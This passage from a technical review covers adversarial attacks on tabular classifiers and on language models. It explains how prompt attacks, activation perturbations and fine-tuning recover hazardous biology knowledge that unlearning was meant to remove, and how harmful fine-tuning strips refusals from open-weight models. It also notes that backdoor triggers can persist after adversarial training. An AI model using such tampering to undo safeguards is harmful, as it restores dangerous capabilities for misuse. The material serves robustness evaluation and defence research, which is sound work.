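| Adult (income) | 84.7 / 17.2 | 53.2 / 16.1 | 43.5 / 33.9 | 43.1 / 37.6 |
| Phishing websites | 93.3 / 0.0 | 92.0 / 26.0 | 78.1 / 75.3 | 89.8 / 76.5 |
| German credit | 90.9 / 57.4 | 17.3 / 15.3 | 8.4 / 8.2 | 11.3 / 11.1 |
| Electricity prices | 62.1 / 62.1 | 75.0 / 69.7 | 64.7 / 63.7 | 83.9 / 81.2 |
| PenDigits (pen strokes) | 81.2 / 80.9 | 70.0 / 66.0 | – | 80.7 / 75.4 |
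| Covertype (forests) | 95.1 / 2.3 | 87.9 / 51.5 | – | 93.6 / 63.9 |

The new attack has the best IDSR on four of the six datasets. Its advantage over ordinary PGD is largest on Phishing and Covertype, where nearly all of PGD's rows were outliers. On Electricity and PenDigits, PGD produced almost no outliers, so changing features directly doesn't always create them. PGD's perturbation limit was also large, reportedly half of each feature's range. A smaller limit might have produced fewer outliers but also fewer successful attacks.

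The outlier test favours the latent attacks because it measures distance in the latent space of the VAE they search, and their objective penalises long moves there. The test as printed is also very lenient, because it compares a distance with a threshold meant for the squared distance. For a latent vector with eight entries, the cut-off is 15.5 instead of about 3.9.

He and colleagues compare attacks, but their results also show that the robustness ranking of models can change with the attack. On PenDigits, TabTransformer was the most robust of the three models against PGD on features (73.2 per cent attack success) and the least robust against the new latent attack (97.4 per cent). The same was true on Covertype, where the success rates were 90.5 per cent for PGD and 99.0 per cent for the latent attack. On Adult, the three models ranked in the same order under both attacks.

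They conclude that the attack depends on how well the VAE reconstructs the data. The clearest case is German credit, which has only 1,000 rows. The VAE recovered just 73.9 per cent of its categories, and no latent attack succeeded more than 18.1 per cent of the time. Reconstruction can't explain everything, though. The VAE reproduced Adult almost perfectly, with 98.6 per cent of categories correct, but the new attack averaged only 43.1 per cent success there. The attack did much better on Phishing, even though the numerical columns were harder to reconstruct.

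The attack may also need more control than a real person has. On the Adult dataset, attacks on the ordinary neural network changed 4.7 of the 12 columns on average. Penalising the total size of the changes cut the success rate from 51 to 29 per cent, but the attacks still changed about 4.6 columns.

### Plausible rows can still break the rules

A row can be statistically plausible but impossible. Suppose a customer's largest transaction is £100 and their average is £95. An attack that raises the average to £102 produces ordinary values in both columns, and the row may lie close to thousands of real ones, but an average can't exceed the maximum. A smooth model of the data doesn't enforce that limit sharply, and a decoder that predicts each column with a small error can easily violate it. Equations are even harder to satisfy, since almost any error in one column breaks them. He and colleagues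 tested for outliers but not for violations of such rules.

In *Deep generative models as an adversarial attack strategy for tabular machine learning*, Dyrmishi, Stoian and colleagues (2024) adapted four generators for tables, three based on GANs and one on a VAE, to turn a real row directly into an adversarial one. They counted an attack as successful only if the new row fooled the model, stayed close to the original and satisfied every known rule for the data. They tested three neural networks on four datasets.

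The VAE-based attack succeeded on at most 18 per cent of rows. In all twelve combinations of model and dataset, its success rate was below the model's error rate on unaltered data. The generator therefore turned some rows that the model already got wrong into failed attacks, by breaking a rule or changing them too much.

Dyrmishi, Stoian and colleagues then added a repair step that makes the smallest change needed to satisfy the rules. Applying it only to the finished rows raised the success rate in 38 of 48 cases. The largest gain was from 31 to 93 per cent, for a GAN-based attack on a credit dataset. The generator was the same in both tests, so the repair accounts for the whole difference. A genetic search designed for constrained data was still the strongest attack in nine of the twelve combinations. The results show that learning a table's distribution doesn't guarantee learning its rules.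 But we can't infer from them how many rows from He and colleagues' row-by-row search are impossible, because that search works differently from these generators.

Researchers don't agree on what counts as a feasible row. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a systematic review, found definitions ranging from simple structural limits to complex domain rules. It is also unclear which changes a human checker would notice. According to *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024), nobody had tested the proposed measures of imperceptibility for tables against human judgement.

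The testing tool in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) gives less weight to successful attacks that produce implausible rows. Its validity check looks for malformed categories, such as a row with two options selected at once, but not for broken relations between columns. The tool also penalizes a malformed category only when the row has moved beyond a distance threshold, so an impossible row close to the original can still count as a full success.

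## Language models attacked through prompts, activations and weights

As with malware features, a change to the numbers that represent a text may not correspond to any real text, but anyone with a copy of a language model can change the numbers inside it directly. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) attacked 65 language models through both prompts and changes to their internals. They tested whether evaluators can use attacks on a model's internals to anticipate harmful prompts that nobody has found yet.

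### Tokens, embeddings, activations and weights

A language model splits a prompt into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It looks up an *embedding* for each token, which is a list of numbers (4,096 of them in Meta's Llama-3-8B). Each layer transforms these lists in turn, producing the model's *activations*, and the last layer gives a probability for every possible next token. The *weights*, which are the numbers that define the transformations, stay the same from one prompt to the next, so changing them affects every later answer. A change to an embedding or an activation affects only the run in which the attacker makes it.

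PGD needs a space in which it can take small steps. Embeddings, activations and weights allow this, but tokens don't because they are discrete. A prompt attacker has to replace whole tokens, and each replacement jumps to a different embedding. The gradient can suggest promising replacements, but it is reliable only near the current embedding and may be badly wrong about the effect of a jump. The attacker therefore has to run the model on many candidates. Testing every possible string is impossible, since Llama 3's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens allows some $10^{102}$ strings of 20 tokens.

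Che and colleagues report that their two gradient-guided prompt attacks ran the model between 2,560 and 25,600 times, while their attacks on embeddings and activations ran it 600 times and computed 600 gradients. These counts are only a rough guide to the computation used, because the attacks processed texts of different lengths.

### Eight methods for removing knowledge

*Unlearning* means training a model further so that it loses some particular knowledge and keeps the rest. Che and colleagues used eight methods to remove hazardous biology knowledge from Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

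- **GradDiff** raises the model's loss on hazardous text while keeping it low on ordinary text.
- **RMU** disrupts the activations that hazardous text produces and preserves the others.
- **RMU+LAT** adds latent adversarial training, which the end of this section describes.
- **RepNoise** pushes the activations for hazardous text towards random noise.
- **ELM** trains the model to imitate one that lacks the knowledge.
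- **RR** (representation rerouting) moves the activations for hazardous topics at right angles to their original direction.
- **TAR** trains the model against a simulated attacker who fine-tunes it.
- **PB&J** removes directions in activation space that matter for hazardous text and little else.

They saved eight versions, or checkpoints, from each training run and added one publicly released TAR model, which makes 65.

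An attack succeeds if it raises the model's accuracy on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on which guessing scores about 25 per cent. This is the reverse of the image experiments, because a robust model here keeps getting the answers wrong.

A model that has forgotten everything would also do badly on WMDP-Bio, so Che and colleagues combine the knowledge lost with the general ability lost. For an original model $M$ and an unlearned version $M'$, the *unlearning score* is

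$$S_{\text{unlearn}}(M')=\frac{[S_{\text{WMDP}}(M)-S_{\text{WMDP}}(M')]-[S_{\text{utility}}(M)-S_{\text{utility}}(M')]}{S_{\text{WMDP}}(M)-S_{\text{WMDP}}(\text{rand})}$$

where "rand" stands for random guessing. Utility is a weighted average of three general tests. Half the weight goes to MT-Bench, which grades long written answers and so registers a loss of fluency, and a quarter each to the multiple-choice tests MMLU and AGIEval. The original model scores 0, and a model that guesses on WMDP-Bio with its other abilities intact scores 1. RR, for example, lowered WMDP-Bio accuracy from 0.70 to 0.26 and utility from about 0.65 to 0.64. Its score is (0.44 − 0.01) / 0.45, or 0.96.

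Five of the eleven attacks changed the prompt. Two used gradients to choose tokens, one searched for text to which the model assigns high probability, one used another language model to propose and revise the text, and one used a prompt written by hand. Of the other six, two perturbed embeddings or the activations of an early layer, within an L2 limit, and four changed the weights. One of those four used *pruning* (deleting the weights that seem to matter least), one fine-tuned the model on unrelated text, and two fine-tuned it on biology papers in different ways.

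Each attack had to find one change that worked across many questions, so an attack is unlikely to have succeeded just by forcing the model to give particular answers.

### The ranking under prompts and under tampering

Che and colleagues call any attack on activations or weights *tampering*. The table gives each method's WMDP-Bio accuracy before any attack, under the most effective prompt attack, and under the most effective tampering attack. Lower accuracy is better, and the numbers in brackets are ranks among the eight methods.

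| Method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original model | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.00 |
| GradDiff | 25% | 27% (1) | 67% (7) | 0.17 |
| RR | 26% | 28% (2) | 66% (6) | 0.96 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% (3) | 36% (1) | 0.09 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% (4) | 65% (5) | 0.78 |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% (5) | 64% (3=) | 0.85 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% (6) | 57% (2) | 0.84 |
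| ELM | 24% | 38% (7) | 71% (8) | 0.95 |
| RMU+LAT | 32% | 39% (8) | 64% (3=) | 0.73 |

GradDiff ranks first under prompt attacks but seventh under tampering attacks, while RMU moves from sixth to second. The two rankings have a correlation of −0.16.

However, GradDiff's first place isn't much of an achievement, because the model may be too damaged to make use of the prompts. Its MT-Bench score fell from 0.78 to 0.13, and Che and colleagues found that GradDiff and TAR models often struggled to write fluent text. RR and RMU are a clearer example of a reversal, since both kept most of their general ability. RR is 6 points better than RMU under prompts but 9 points worse under tampering.

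Many of the other changes in rank are between methods with nearly equal accuracy. Five methods score between 64 and 67 per cent under tampering, and each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.3 points because WMDP-Bio has about 1,270 questions. Each row also shows only one checkpoint, which Che and colleagues chose because it had the method's highest unlearning score before the attacks. Another checkpoint of the same method might resist the attacks better.

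Not every gain represents recovered knowledge. The best prompt attack raised accuracy by 5 points on the original model, which had unlearned nothing. Some prompts may simply help a model answer multiple-choice biology questions.

### Most of the damage comes from the weights

The tampering column combines attacks on activations and attacks on weights. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a consultancy's summary of the study, gives separate figures for five kinds of internal attack. The correlation compares how much an attack raised each model's accuracy with how much the best of the five prompt attacks raised it, and counts models with higher unlearning scores more heavily.

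| Internal attack | Changes | Correlation with best prompt attack | How often it did better | Average relative strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| embedding | embeddings | 0.58 | 54% | 0.99 |
| activation | activations | 0.66 | 72% | 2.94 |
| pruning | weights | 0.87 | 20% | 0.17 |
| fine-tuning on unrelated text | weights | 0.84 | 51% | 1.72 |
| better of two biology fine-tuning attacks | weights | −0.16 | 98% | 8.12 |

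The last share matches Che and colleagues' statement that fine-tuning did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of 65 models. The other shares therefore probably count models too, though they describe them in the caption as shares of all prompt attacks. The relative strengths are less informative because dividing by small gains can produce very large ratios. For example, the best prompt attack raised PB&J's accuracy by only one point.

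Fine-tuning on biology papers was much stronger than either activation attack. It recovered more than 30 points for every method that preserved general ability, and the largest gains from any tampering attack on those methods were 31 to 47 points. The tampering ranking therefore mainly reflects robustness to weight changes, and it doesn't show how the eight methods would rank if the attacker could change only activations.

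Che and colleagues say that fine-tuning undid the unlearning within 16 steps, but their list of settings also includes runs of 25 and 50 steps. This discrepancy doesn't affect their stronger finding that a single fine-tuning update raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight unlearning methods.

Fine-tuning can also teach a model new information. *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that some tests of unlearning add substantial new information to the model, so a rise in accuracy may reflect new learning instead of knowledge that the unlearning failed to remove. This is a concern for the attacks that used hazardous papers. The single update used only a small set of harmless papers, which could hardly have taught the model the answers to so many hazardous questions, so most of that knowledge was probably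 still in the weights.

### Three components behind eleven attacks

The results form a grid with a row for each of the 65 models and a column for each of the 11 attacks. If the success rates of all five prompt attacks rose and fell together from model to model, one number per model could summarise those five columns. *Principal component analysis* finds the few combinations of columns that reproduce as much of the variation as possible. Three combinations explain 89 per cent of the variation in attack success. Che and colleagues conclude that different attacks exploit related mechanisms inside the models.

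That conclusion may be too strong. They describe centring the data but not putting the attacks on a common scale, so attacks with large effects contribute most of the variation. Biology fine-tuning often raised accuracy by 30 points or more, while the best prompt attack usually raised it by less than 10. Three components could therefore describe fine-tuning very well and still miss much of what separates the prompt attacks. Consistent with this, the first component mainly separates the two biology fine-tuning attacks from the other nine.

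All 65 models come from the same original model, and most are successive checkpoints of eight training runs. This limits how many independent patterns the grid can contain. Che and colleagues warn that their models are not independent observations, which is also a reason to treat the correlations in the table cautiously.

### The argument for a conservative estimate

A prompt attack gives only a lower bound on what prompts can extract from a model. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025) tested eight unlearning methods on three families of models and recovered up to 57.3 per cent accuracy from ELM with a simple change to the prompt. The best of Che and colleagues' five prompt attacks reached only 38 per cent on their ELM model. The models differ, so the gap doesn't measure exactly what the five attacks missed, but it shows that a low score under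 a few prompts guarantees little about other prompts.

Che and colleagues propose testing models under more severe conditions than a user could create, as engineers design buildings to hold several times their expected load. They reason that a user can extract knowledge through prompts only if the model still contains it, and that an attacker who can change activations or weights has more ways to extract it and can use gradients to find them. If even this attacker recovers little, a user who can only write prompts should recover little too. Casper (2025), in *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks*, therefore recommends fine-tuning attacks even for evaluating models whose weights will never be public.

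The comparison with a building is limited because fine-tuning and prompting are different kinds of change, with no common unit of severity. A model that resists fine-tuning attacks may still fail against prompts, whereas a beam that holds three tonnes will also hold one.

### Prediction and bounds

The correlations alone can't support a conservative estimate. Suppose an internal attack raises the accuracy of three models by 1, 2 and 3 points, and the best prompt attack raises it by 10, 20 and 30. The correlation is perfect, but the internal attack underestimates the prompt attack's effect by a factor of ten for each model.

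Pruning has the highest correlation with the best prompt attack, 0.87, but outperformed it on only 20 per cent of models. Biology fine-tuning outperformed the best prompt attack on 98 per cent of models, but its correlation was −0.16. An evaluator could use pruning to guess which of two models is more vulnerable to prompts, or biology fine-tuning to estimate a level of attack success that prompts are unlikely to exceed.

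To test prediction more directly, Che and colleagues fitted linear models that estimate the success of the most effective prompt attack from the results of a few other attacks. They left out one unlearning method at a time and predicted its results using a model fitted to the others. With three attacks as predictors, the best combination of prompt attacks explained 77 per cent of the variation, rising to 82 per cent when internal attacks were also allowed. Internal attacks therefore add only a little information for an evaluator who has already run several prompt attacks. They did not consistently improve predictions of the average prompt attack's success.

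The five prompt attacks are strongly correlated (0.78 to 0.97), so each is easy to predict from the rest. Che and colleagues argue that future attacks may be less similar, which could make internal attacks more useful. That is possible, but an unfamiliar prompt attack might also have little in common with the internal attacks.

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute supplied one such unfamiliar attack, a prompt attack whose details they kept from the other co-authors. The correlations were weaker than before but remained clear for pruning and for fine-tuning on unrelated text. Biology fine-tuning did at least as well as the institute's attack on 60 of the 65 models, down from 64. When Che and colleagues tried to predict results on the institute's own biology test, most internal attacks added little predictive power beyond WMDP-Bio accuracy. Success at recovering knowledge on one biology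 test may therefore not carry over to another.

The estimate did worse in a smaller experiment on *jailbreaks*, attacks that make a model comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse. Fine-tuning beat the best of the five prompt attacks on eight of nine models, and the developer of the ninth had trained it not to refuse. But the internal attacks, which had only one turn of conversation, generally did not beat Cascade, a commercial attack that spreads its prompts over several turns. A prompt attacker can therefore have options, such as extra turns, that the supposedly stronger attacker lacks.

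### Activations that no prompt produces

An embedding attack would give a true upper bound only if its budget included the embeddings of every prompt the evaluator cares about and its search found the worst point within that budget. Che and colleagues limited how far their attack could move the embeddings of one fixed instruction, so many other prompts fall outside the budget. This may be why the attack beat the best prompt attack on only 54 per cent of models.

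Raising the limit far enough would include all prompts of a given length, but also vastly more combinations of numbers that match no prompt. Deeper layers have the same problem, since Casper and colleagues note that real inputs generally can't produce every possible state of a hidden layer. A model could therefore fail under an activation attack and still be safe from every prompt. Unlike a user typing into a chat window, an attacker on the link between a device and a server could directly transmit a state that no prompt produces.

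Kumari and colleagues examined this gap in image classifiers by searching for pixel changes that would reproduce harmful activations, and most of the extra weakness found by attacking activations disappeared. Che and colleagues' activation attack beat the best prompt attack on 72 per cent of models, but they did not run the equivalent search for prompts, so it is unclear how much of that advantage an undiscovered prompt could match.

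Weight attacks have no such correspondence with prompts, since a prompt leaves the weights unchanged. The claim that fine-tuning gives a conservative estimate rests on the results of comparisons so far. The estimate is most useful when a model resists fine-tuning, because that would be good evidence that prompts will also fail. But TAR, the only method in this study that largely withstood fine-tuning, had lost so much general ability that its resistance means little. RR, at 28 per cent under prompts and 66 per cent under tampering, could be dangerously vulnerable to some unknown prompt or quite safe from all of them.

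### Tampering with 21 open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight model and change its weights, so weight changes are a real threat whether or not their effects predict anything about prompt attacks. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) measured this threat in *TAMPERBENCH*, using 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. They tested whether the models keep refusing harmful requests, but did not test whether dangerous knowledge had been removed. Eight of their nine attacks fine-tune the weights, and the ninth perturbs embeddings. Two of the eight fine-tuning attacks use harmless data to represent accidental damage.

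Their main measure, StrongREJECT, grades answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 according to whether the model complies and how specific and convincing the answer is. They tried 40 settings for each combination of attack and model and kept the one that produced the most harmful answers.

An Lp limit on the weights would be hard to interpret, so the evaluation limits the loss of ability instead. An attack's result counts only if the model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, falls by no more than 10 per cent of its original value. Without this rule, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B produced by one fine-tuning attack scored 18 per cent on MMLU-Pro, down from the original model's 59 per cent. Such a model may agree to every request but be of little use to anyone who wants to cause harm.

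Every model had at least one attack that raised its score above 0.74 within the limit. The strongest attack on 14 of the 21 models was fine-tuning that teaches the model to give in to jailbreak prompts, with an average score of 0.84. The two simpler kinds of harmful fine-tuning averaged 0.82 and 0.81. The embedding attack was comparatively mild on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which agrees with Che and colleagues' finding that changes to the weights cause most of the harm.

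Defences made little difference. Among the released models with added protection, the TAR version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct lowered the worst score by 0.12, but TAR again greatly reduced the model's ability. Its accuracy on MMLU-Pro before any attack was about 18 per cent, compared with 45 per cent for the unprotected model.

The comparison of defences also depended on the strength of the attack. Hossain and colleagues tuned a defence called Booster against a weakened attack, which used fewer training steps and a small share of harmful data. On Qwen3-8B, the defence cut the score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Under the full attack, every version of the two defences tested, tuned or untuned, scored at least 0.82. A developer who tested only the weak attack would see a large improvement that a determined attacker could remove.

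These models are small, but the few larger ones that Hossain and colleagues tried were no safer. After harmful fine-tuning, Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93 and the 8-billion-parameter version scored 0.83. TamperBench doesn't search for harmful prompts, so it doesn't test whether its ranking of models would also hold for users who can only prompt them.

### Training on perturbed activations

*Latent adversarial training* uses activation attacks to improve a model instead of testing it. Split the network into a first part $f$, which turns an input into activations, and a second part $g$, which turns activations into an output. With $\delta$ for a change to the activations, the training solves

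$$\min_\theta\sum_i\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|_p\le\epsilon} L\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Ordinary adversarial training perturbs the input, as in $f(x_i+\delta_i)$. Casper and colleagues perturb the activations instead, hoping that this training will also cover failures from inputs the developer never thought to try. They don't assume that a real attacker can reach the activations.

Latent adversarial training worked best on images. Casper and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with latent and with pixel perturbations, then tested it on 18 attacks from ImageNet-UA. Latent training improved the overall trade-off between clean accuracy and accuracy under attack 68 per cent more than pixel training did. Most of the pixel-trained checkpoints were less robust to these attacks than before the training. For a text classifier tested on misleading passages written by people, latent training's advantage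 over training on perturbed embeddings was only 1.1 per cent. In some language-model experiments, both latent and ordinary adversarial training made a model more likely to respond to a hidden trigger planted in its training data.

Casper later said that latent adversarial training had helped but had not solved the problem as hoped. Che and colleagues' results are consistent with his assessment. Prompt attacks raised the RMU model's accuracy by 8 points, and tampering raised it by 31. With latent adversarial training added, the gains were 7 and 32 points.
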